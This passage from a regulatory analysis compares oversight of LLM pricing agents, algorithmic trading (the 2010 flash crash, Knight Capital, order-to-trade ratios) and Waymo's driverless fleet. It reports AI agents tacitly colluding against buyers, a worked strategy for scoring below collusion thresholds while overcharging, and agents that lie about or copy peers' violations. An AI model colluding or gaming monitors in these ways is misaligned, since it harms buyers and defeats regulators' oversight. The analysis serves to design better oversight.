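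Firms could also score well while harming buyers. Suppose each firm makes 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. The total is 60 units of each product, so the price is $70, the same as under complete division, and each firm earns $1,550 a round, more than it would by competing. But the HHI would be 0.51 and the CV 0.17, both below their competitive levels, so the run would fall in tier 0. The signal for unusually similar quantities might flag the firms, depending on its threshold. Nothing suggests that the agents found this strategy, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

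A regulator can reduce this risk by measuring prices directly. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, did so in a game where two firms run by the model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices. On Garra's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. With a prompt that tended to produce high prices, the results were:

| Intervention | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
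| Warning in the prompt that someone monitors the market | 0.24 |
| Deductions from profit that grow with past overcharging | 0.08 |
| Additional seller with random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 |

The warning worked better here than the written prohibition did in the Cournot market, though Garra tested one model with only seven runs per condition. The agents knew nothing about the formula for the deductions and saw only their reduced profits. Keeping a formula secret makes it harder to game, but a company cannot deliberately comply with a rule it doesn't know. Garra could calculate the competitive price because he had set the costs and the demand. A real regulator would have to estimate it, partly from cost figures that companies have a reason to exaggerate.

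Agents should find it harder to satisfy several indicators at once without behaving well. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for simulating societies of agents, uses eleven but still describes them as a deliberately partial scorecard. It counts violations cumulatively instead of reporting rates, so that a sudden burst remains visible.

### Finding the firm responsible

An HHI measures concentration in a market but does not identify which firm caused it. If firm 1 stops making product B, the HHI for B jumps to 1, even though firm 2 has changed nothing. In one run of the experiment, the system was taking 100% of firm 2's profit while listing firm 1 as clear. That may have been fair, because CV is calculated separately for each firm, but HHI alone could not justify treating the firms differently. Indicators for individual firms, like the order-to-trade ratios that stock exchanges monitor,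 avoid this problem but can miss what firms do together. As the number of agents grows, each one's share of responsibility shrinks, and *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that penalties based on collective outcomes then lose their effect.

One way to identify a colluding firm is to look for profits it passed up. A firm that stays out of its rival's product forgoes $200 every round, which a self-interested firm would be expected to take. Economists call such a missed gain regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes a test for markets in which sellers set prices. The test uses one seller's own data to check whether its regret is low, without inspecting its algorithm. But sales records do not show how many units a seller would have sold at a price it never tried. The approach, introduced in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), therefore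 requires sellers to keep additional data. The refined test no longer requires a seller's algorithm to give every possible price some chance of being used.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) proposes testing instead whether agents punish a firm that stops cooperating, since this enforcement holds a cartel together. Such tests provide better evidence than the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of market concentration, but they take more work for each firm or market. A regulator could use easily computed indicators to choose which markets to test.

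### Timing and scale

Indicators also take time to reveal a problem. In runs with sanctions, the first sanction took effect around round five on average. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, accepting that the detector would miss some early collusion. The system also refused 244 requests to suspend a firm because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough. If each round were a day, buyers could be overcharged for most of a week before a sanction took effect. But acting faster is also risky, because the toll experiment showed that a regulator that intervenes again before agents have adjusted can no longer tell what its last intervention did.

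Results from two firms may not carry over to a large market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices rose 22% above the competitive level with two language-model agents and 36% with three, but 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm ended the collusion. Pairing language models from different companies did not end it in the Cournot experiment, so a regulator cannot assume that a variety of model suppliers will keep a market competitive.

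The indicators would still take little computing power to calculate in a large population. If a million agents trade in 1,000 markets, the detector calculates 1,000 concentration figures per round rather than comparing half a trillion pairs of agents. An outsider can also recompute every sanction, because the rules and the log are public. The outsider would catch a fine that broke the published rules, but would confirm a fine on the firms selling at $57.50 and find no violation by those charging $70.

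## Algorithmic trading

Stock markets were full of autonomous agents long before language models existed. EU law, as quoted in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), defines algorithmic trading as trading where "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", such as price or quantity. Such a program's orders can reach an exchange only through a broker or another firm that a regulator supervises, and most of the law places its duties on that firm.

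### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and its counterpart for futures jointly reported that one investor's program had begun selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, shortly before the fall. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume rose when other programs started rapidly trading contracts back and forth, so the investor's program sold faster even as prices fell.

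Selling at that pace broke no rule. Five years later, however, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Investigators struggled to establish what had happened because each exchange kept its own records. FINRA (2026), the industry body that supervises American brokers, recalls in a letter to the SEC that the available data were too poor to reconstruct the exchanges' order books. In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build a single record of all orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges also began to pause trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far too quickly.

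### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Another rule was already on its way when the crash happened. The SEC had proposed it in January 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and adopted it that November. Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so under the broker's identifier. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to

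- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit,
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates,
- keep out people and accounts that the broker has not authorised, and
- send reports of completed trades immediately to surveillance staff.

This is regimentation, since a rejected order never reaches the market. The credit and capital limits apply to each customer's total, so splitting an order, as the purchasing agents did with their two orders of 450 euros, doesn't get around them. But a broker sees only the orders that pass through it. A customer with a limit of $10 million at each of three brokers can reach $30 million in total without exceeding any broker's limit.

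The rule requires "appropriate" limits and leaves the numbers to the broker, which knows its customers better than the SEC does but also earns money from their trading. The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends basing that certification on periodic tests and notes that people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must register with FINRA.

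### Knight Capital

The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's servers but missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the function since.

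On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. Power Peg started filling them and, without its counter, didn't stop when they were filled. Within 45 minutes, Knight had made 4 million trades, buying $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and selling $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and prices moved by over 10%. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

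Knight had the information it needed to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. The position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have ended the episode almost at once. But the limit was not connected to the system that sent orders. A person had to watch a screen that showed positions but not limits, and remember the limit.

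The required reviews had not found these gaps. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than stating that it complied. The SEC found that Knight had been violating the rule since it took effect in July 2011, but it brought its case only after the loss.

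Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm, to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Deterrence theory is of little use here, because Knight gained nothing from the malfunction and already had strong reasons to avoid it. The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant, acceptable to the SEC's staff, to examine how it wrote and installed its software, and this may have been more useful than the payment.

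A broker can also have a working control but set it too loosely. In 2016, Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle SEC charges over ineffective trading controls. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it had allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, about 63 days' worth of trading. An inspector who checked only whether Merrill Lynch had a size limit would have missed the problem.

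### Testing and kill functions in Europe

EU law also regulates how firms develop and run their algorithms. Article 17 of the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since 2018, requires firms to test and monitor their trading systems and tell regulators that they use them. A technical standard known as RTS 6 adds the details:

- Before using a new or substantially changed algorithm, a firm tests it in an environment separate from live trading.
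- The firm keeps a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange.
- Staff monitor trading in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- Once a year, the firm assesses its own systems and checks that they can handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. Its internal auditors review the resulting report and senior managers approve it.

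A kill function could have cut Knight's 45 minutes of erroneous trading to a few, if someone had been willing to use it. Stopping a broker's main trading system is expensive if the alarm is false, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect. The yearly assessment has the same weakness as Knight's reviews, since the firm decides which failures to consider. Regulators can ask for the report, but they must know the firm well enough to notice what it omits.

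RTS 6 also requires pre-trade controls. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* lists them as limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages, plus a throttle on algorithms that repeat the same trade. Firms can apply these limits as hard blocks, which stop an order, or as soft blocks, which a trader can override after a warning.

Soft blocks failed at Citigroup's London office in May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million worth of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's FCA, Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of it. The trader overrode a pop-up warning without having to read all the alerts it contained, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day. It sold $1.4 billion worth before he cancelled the order, and share prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic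 countries. British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in 2024.

After that crash, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinated a review of firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, as Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* recounts. The rules had been in effect for six years, but CMS reports that the review found firms' practices often diverged and were "not always robust". In February, ESMA (2026) published guidance that aims to make supervision more consistent and also touches on the growing use of artificial intelligence in trading.

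### Codes for algorithms

When an EU firm reports a trade to its regulator, it must identify the person or algorithm that decided on the trade and the one that carried it out. The firm chooses a code for each algorithm, uses it consistently and never assigns it to another algorithm. A regulator investigating 300 suspicious trades might find that 280 carry the same code, and could then ask the firm for that algorithm's test results.

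The codes are easy to issue because firms assign their own, but they mean little outside the firm that chose them. If 50 firms buy the same program from one vendor, the regulator sees 50 unrelated codes. It can't tell from the reports that a single flaw might affect all 50 firms, or that an apparent consensus among traders comes from one piece of software.

### Order-to-trade ratios

Trading programs send many orders that never lead to a trade. An exchange can measure this with the order-to-trade ratio. The EU version, which exchanges calculate for each member and each product, is

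(orders ÷ trades) − 1,

where "orders" includes messages that change or cancel an earlier order. A member that sends 1,000 messages and completes 20 trades has a ratio of 49. Exchanges set a maximum and can penalise members that exceed it.

The ratio is a control indicator that is only weakly related to misconduct. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, has to update its offers whenever prices change, so it can have a very high ratio while helping other traders. A spoofer who places ten large fake orders, cancels all ten and makes ten real trades generates 30 messages and ten trades, which gives a low ratio of 2.

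Members can also lower the ratio artificially. If the member with a ratio of 49 adds 80 orders for one share each, and all of them trade, it has 1,080 messages and 100 trades, and its ratio drops to 9.8. To counter this, EU exchanges also calculate the ratio by volume. Suppose the original messages covered 500,000 shares, of which 2,000 traded. The ratio by volume was 249, and the 80 one-share trades reduce it only to about 239.

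Studies suggest that charging traders for messages can damage the market. Canada's market regulator began billing brokers partly by number of messages in April 2012. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that message traffic then fell by about 30%, while the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened by 9%, which makes trading more expensive. Friederich and Payne found that fewer shares were on offer at the best prices after the Italian exchange introduced a fee on high ratios of orders to trades the same year. However, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found that a fee in Oslo had little effect on liquidity, possibly because the exchange exempted some kinds of orders that help other traders.

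India has recently moved in the same direction as Oslo. Since April 2026, according to Outlook Money's *Sebi Revises Order-To-Trade Ratio Framework For Algo Trading*, its order-to-trade penalties have not applied to orders from designated market makers, or to orders for share options priced within 40% or 20 rupees of the option's premium, whichever is wider. This exempts orders between 60 and 140 rupees for an option with a premium of 100 rupees, and between 10 and 50 rupees for one with a premium of 30. The ratio therefore mainly covers orders far from the market price, which are unlikely to trade. This makes it less useful against spoofing, because a spoofer's orders usually have to be close to the market price to mislead anyone.

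### The Consolidated Audit Trail

To detect spoofing, a regulator needs records of orders, including cancelled ones. Suppose a customer places large orders to sell a share through broker A, which pushes the price down, then buys the share cheaply through broker B and cancels the sell orders. Broker A sees only the cancelled orders, and broker B sees only the purchase. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gives each customer one identifier across all brokers and links every step of an order, from the customer's instruction through each broker and exchange to the trade or cancellation. A surveillance program can search this record for customers who repeatedly cancel large orders on one side of the market just after trading on the other. FINRA says it uses the data to look for spoofing, insider trading and other manipulation, and to decide which brokers to examine more closely.

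The Consolidated Audit Trail now takes in far more data than it was designed for. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 allowed for about 58 billion records a day. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day. At that volume, even a tiny false-alarm rate per event would produce more alerts than investigators could handle, so surveillance programs have to look for patterns across many orders.

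The CAT was supposed to cost about $56 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 was $248 million, and after several rounds of savings the budget for 2026 is about $156 million. At 2024's volume, that is roughly one dollar per million events, excluding what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their reports.

The record has other limits:

- **Errors.** In March 2026, brokers' reports had an error rate of 0.46% for shares and 0.14% for options, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026). At the rate for shares, a billion records contain 4.6 million errors.
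- **Names.** To protect privacy, the SEC has let the operators remove customers' names and addresses. Regulators can follow a customer's trading by identifier but have to ask brokers who the customer is.
- **Futures.** The CAT covers shares and options, so it would not contain the futures orders with which the flash crash began.

The accuracy of the record also depends on firms' clocks. A proposed SEC rule would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is long enough for a fast program to place and cancel an order, so the record might show events at the two firms in the wrong order.

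Exchanges and FINRA jointly run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which has led to years of disputes. When FINRA wrote its letter, the CAT's committee had 28 votes. Four groups of exchanges held 21 of them, and major decisions needed 19, so two groups together could block a decision. FINRA had one vote, although it oversees off-exchange trading, which accounts for over 40% of share volume.

The main dispute over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is about who pays for it. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding order but left the system in place (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The court objected mainly to a provision that let exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). In March 2026, the SEC replaced the order with a two-year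 model that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that model as well, and the court refused to suspend it that July.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system that collects trade data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that brokers and exchanges would send their data directly to the SEC, and Congress would fund the system. The SEC would repeal Rule 613 and replace it with its own reporting rules. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. The SEC would then both decide what data to collect and answer for the cost, which should discourage it from demanding data it doesn't need. However, market surveillance would depend on each year's budget negotiations.

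### Retail algorithms in India

Most of these rules were written for banks and professional trading firms. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued a framework for ordinary investors who trade through programs, either their own or a vendor's. These investors connect to a broker through an API, an interface that lets one program send instructions to another.

In India, every order from an algorithm has to carry an identifier. An order without a valid one will not go through, according to *SEBI Algo Trading Rules and Regulations in India*, a guide by the broker FYERS. Unlike in the EU, the exchange issues the identifier, so it can recognise the same registered strategy wherever it appears. Investors who write their own programs and send no more than ten orders a second can use a generic identifier instead of seeking approval for each strategy.

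This threshold spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it allows ten orders a second, or 225,000 over a trading day of six and a quarter hours. The generic identifier also doesn't distinguish one strategy from another. If 5,000 investors copied the same flawed program from a website and each stayed within the threshold, they could together send 50,000 orders a second, and the identifiers would not show that they were running the same code.

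Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) explains that vendors must register "white box" strategies, whose logic they disclose to users, with the exchange. To sell "black box" strategies, whose logic stays hidden, they also need a research analyst's licence from SEBI. The licence makes a person answerable for a program that its users can't examine, but it doesn't make the program easier to check.

Brokers are responsible for both kinds. According to TaxTMI, the framework treats the broker as the principal and the vendor as its agent, so an investor with a complaint about a vendor's program can turn to the broker. That gives brokers a reason to be selective about vendors. It may also lead them to reject small vendors whose programs are harmless but not worth the cost of checking.

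SEBI postponed the start date twice because brokers were not ready. It then set the deadlines listed in Outlook Business' *Sebi Extends Deadline to Implement Retail Algo Trading by April 2026*. Brokers had to register at least one product and one strategy by the end of October 2025 and complete a mock trading session by 3 January 2026. Those that missed a deadline could not take on new retail clients for API trading from 5 January. The framework has applied in full only since 1 April 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it has reduced losses or manipulation.

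### Depending on a few gateways

Almost none of these rules refer to the number of trading programs. FINRA supervises about 3,200 brokers, and the United States has 29 exchanges. Regulators examine those firms, and the firms' computers check the orders.

| Check | Who carries it out | What the work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls | Broker's software | Orders |
| Yearly review | The firm itself | Firms and their systems |
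| Algorithm identifiers | Firms in the EU, exchanges in India | Algorithms |
| Order-to-trade ratio | Exchange | Members and products |
| Audit trail | SEC, FINRA and exchanges | Orders, changes and cancellations |

This arrangement works because an order has no effect until an exchange accepts it, and exchanges accept orders only from their members. Similarly, a purchasing agent has to go through a bank or card company, which could apply a spending limit across all of a customer's agents, reject duplicate purchases and require an identifier for each agent. Regulators already supervise banks, so they could impose such duties without first finding every agent.

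Many other agent actions don't pass through a comparable gateway. An agent can send an email, edit a shared document or publish a defamatory review without a supervised firm's approval. Lawmakers could try to create a gateway by placing duties on the companies that host AI models, since every step of a hosted agent runs on their servers. But an operator can avoid these companies by running an open model on its own machines, much as Minsky's rogue agents bypass their controllers.

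Orders are also unusually easy to check. Each one states a product, a price and a quantity in a standard format, and a broker can compare the price with the market price. An agent's email to a supplier can't be checked this way, so checking it would probably require a classifier, which would produce false alarms.

A kill function suits trading better than most other work because cancelling an unexecuted order usually leaves nothing to clean up. Even so, stopping the system could not undo the 4 million trades Knight had already completed. In other work, an agent stopped halfway through a task, such as moving a company's customer records, could leave the records split between two systems. For such tasks, the operator would need a tested way to finish or reverse the work as well as a way to stop it.

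## Driverless fleets that share one software version

What a regulator learns about one Waymo car usually applies to thousands, because Waymo owns its cars and they run two generations of one driving system. Regulators of driverless cars have this advantage, but they lack a gateway like the one every share order passes through, where each turn could be approved before the car makes it. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

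### A permit for roads, not for releases

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California goes through three stages with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV): testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and applying for a deployment permit. Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage. The company also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. To collect fares, it must meet separate requirements set by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), as a letter to Waymo from the CPUC (2026) explains. According to the California State Assembly, only 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, and six have permits to test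 without one.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that require new approval, including driving on a new type of road, in a new area or at different hours, adding a car model, and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. A new software release is not on the list, so a company can replace its software under the same permit.

This arrangement lets a company install an urgent safety fix without waiting for the DMV. The DMV may also have approved a safety case for software that, as a result, no longer runs in any car. When the DMV investigates an incident, it can ask which version the car was running.

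### Crash reports and police notices

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, collects crash reports from the companies it names in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company has five days to report a crash if its automated driving system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital,
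- involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist being hit, or
- set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow.

Companies include most lesser crashes in a monthly report. They can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each late, incomplete or false report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the crash reports companies file provide numbers of crashes but not crash rates, because companies don't have to state how many cars they run or how far the cars drive. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential, which can prevent outsiders from grouping crashes by version.

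A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything does not have to appear in these reports. Commenters asked for changes this year, but NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) argues that requiring reports of near misses would increase the burden on companies, which the agency estimates at 19,208 hours a year. That is the work of about 11 full-time employees for the whole industry, including makers of driver-assistance systems.

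California's police can now record some of what the crash reports omit. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The DMV's regulation attaches no fine to a notice. Under the law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. Critics quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line objected that the law did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to pass it on. The DMV has since warned, in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), that a company that fails to forward notices in time can lose its permit.

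Notices are more useful as data than as punishment. An officer who issues one has to record the number plate, time, place and alleged violation, but not the software version. If 20 cars get notices for the same illegal turn, one software defect may be the cause, but the DMV has to request the version numbers to find out.

### One correction for the whole fleet

Federal law treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so a company has to recall a faulty release as it would a faulty brake. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners and waits for them to bring in their cars, but Waymo has no outside owners to notify and can correct its cars with a software update.

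A regulator can define a recall by software version. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo driving systems with software older than the release of 7 November 2024, and estimates that all of them had the defect.

A single incident can be enough to start a correction across a fleet, whereas fining a human driver for driving into a flood would change that driver's behaviour at most. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo made operational changes the same day. NHTSA (2026) confirmed in a letter to the company that the subsequent recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

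Companies sometimes file a recall after they have already repaired the cars. In December 2025, Waymo filed one because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that all the affected cars already had the corrected software. The recall left a public record of the defect and the remedy that regulators can compare with later incidents, though it came too late to protect anyone directly.

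### One defect in every car

Waymo's trouble with motorway construction zones shows what happens when a correction fails. The dates below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and from Sataua, Rivers and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones |
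| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and cars start returning to freeways on 25 June |
| Late July | Waymo begins to bring back freeway rides for passengers |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, and Waymo then pauses freeway rides nationwide |
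| 20 November | Waymo announces two recalls |

The June update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones and slow them down when they might be in one. Every car capable of driverless operation had the update by the end of the month, so the whole fleet was affected when it proved insufficient. According to Waymo, none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. The DMV nevertheless called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because there were workers and equipment in the zones the cars entered. In another incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

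The second November recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed one of the two problems before filing, but was still working on a fix for the other at the end of November.

When every car in a fleet has the same defect, a regulator can't take only the faulty ones off the road, as it could with a mixed fleet. California's rules allow the DMV to immediately suspend any vehicle under an open federal recall. In November, that could have included Waymo's whole fleet in the state. The rules also allow narrower restrictions, such as fewer cars, shorter hours, limits on road types, or a person in every car. The DMV barred Waymo's cars only from freeways, where the defect was dangerous, and left the city service running.

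Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will lift the restriction. Most of the evidence will come from Waymo, which also decided that the June update was ready. The DMV could ask for tests at construction sites that Waymo's engineers had not seen when they wrote the fix. Waymo could also limit how many cars a future defect affects by installing each release in a small part of the fleet first, although the other cars would then wait longer for any safety improvement.

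### What Waymo's crash comparison measures

Waymo's own figures suggest that its cars are much safer than human drivers. The company compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with an estimate for comparable human drivers. It reports 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

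Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the reduction as 841 injury crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, and that human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance, or 3.8 per million miles.

An independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). The overall reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reported, but this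 does not show that Waymo exaggerated, because the two studies cover different distances and may count different kinds of crash.

The DMV's decision concerned something that crash rates do not measure. The 11 closed-lane incidents would not add to Waymo's crash count because nobody was hit. The average over all driving can also look excellent even if the cars handle one uncommon situation badly.

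The 270 million miles also combine many software versions. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the record. In its first million miles, a new release as safe as the average so far would be expected to have about 0.7 injury crashes, and one twice as dangerous about 1.4, so a single crash would be compatible with either. Simulations and road tests of specific situations are more informative about a new release than the crash record.

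The DMV can check part of the comparison itself, because its new rules require companies to report each car's mileage every quarter and to submit their federal crash reports. It can use these to calculate the companies' crash rates within California, but it would still need a fair estimate of the crash rate for human drivers on the same roads.

### When 400 audits are worth eight

Shared software makes an individual audit more informative but makes further audits of the same version less so. Suppose a regulator audits m cars per version, and the results of any two audits of the same version have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one result gives no information about the next. If r is 1, all copies of a version pass or all fail. Each result then partly repeats the m − 1 others from its version, which multiplies the variance of the estimated violation rate by the design effect:

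1 + (m − 1)r.

With 400 audits spread evenly over four versions, m is 100. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 400 audits are equivalent to 400/50.5, or about eight, independent observations. The table gives the widest margin of error at 95% confidence. The margins in the last two rows are rough because the formula is unreliable for so few observations.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Independent observations | Margin of error (percentage points) |
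|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 201 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 37 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 8 | 35 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 49 |

More audits of the same four versions would add little information, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 4/r independent observations, which is eight when r is 0.5. Spreading the original 400 audits over 40 versions would reduce the design effect to 5.5 and provide the equivalent of about 73 independent observations.

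This calculation applies when the four versions are a sample from a larger group, such as all the versions on the market or those that companies will release next year. If they are the only versions in use and the regulator wants to know how they behave now, it can estimate each version's violation rate to within about ten percentage points by auditing that version 100 times.

Audits of a single software version have to cover different situations. The seven cars that drove between cones on 18 May are closer to one observation than to seven, because the same software was responding to similar scenes. Sending 100 cars past one construction site would reveal little more than sending a few. An auditor should therefore vary the road layout, light and weather, rather than just test more cars. The number of tests needed depends on the variety of situations and the number of releases, so a fleet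 ten times as large would need no more tests, although it would produce more crash reports and police notices.

### Language-model agents built on shared models

Waymo writes the software, owns the cars, chooses where they drive and installs the updates. With agents built on language models, several companies usually divide this work. A developer supplies the model, and thousands of operators add their own instructions, tools and memory.

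These additions can change behaviour a great deal, as a single warning in the prompt did in Garra's pricing experiment. So if 1,000 companies build purchasing agents on four models, testing the four models reveals little about any one company's agents.

The agents still share some weaknesses. A model that is easily fooled by forged approvals may be fooled in many of the 1,000 companies, whatever instructions each company gives it. Suppose the correlation between agents on the same model is only 0.1. Testing one agent would then reveal little about another, so a regulator couldn't clear a whole group by testing one member. But 400 audits divided equally among the four models would still provide only as much information as 37 independent observations.

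Corrections also spread less easily among AI agents than through a driverless fleet. A developer can release a better model, but some operators will stay with the old one, and the developer cannot update copies that operators have downloaded. Operators that do switch have to test their agents again, because the new model may handle their instructions differently.

A regulator could define an agent's version more broadly, as the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions, and require operators to record it for every action. It could also adapt California's list to require new approval when an operator gives an agent a new power, such as a payment card or access to medical records. The list would still miss some important changes, like the warning added to Garra's prompt. Memory is even harder to include, because two agents that start out identical can behave differently after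 a month of dealing with different suppliers, even if no one has released a new version.

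## Peer reporting among AI agents

Other agents often see violations that a regulator cannot. If two purchasing agents split a 900-euro order, a third agent working from the same shopping list may notice both halves. The token scheme described earlier paid agents to check one another, but it assumed that every violation comes with evidence that others can quickly verify. Agents built on language models may misjudge the violations they see, lie about them, ignore them or copy them. Several experiments and one large security incident in 2026 show how often they do.

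### Competing for votes, users and fish

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three environments in which agents compete and can report rivals for breaking norms.

| | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
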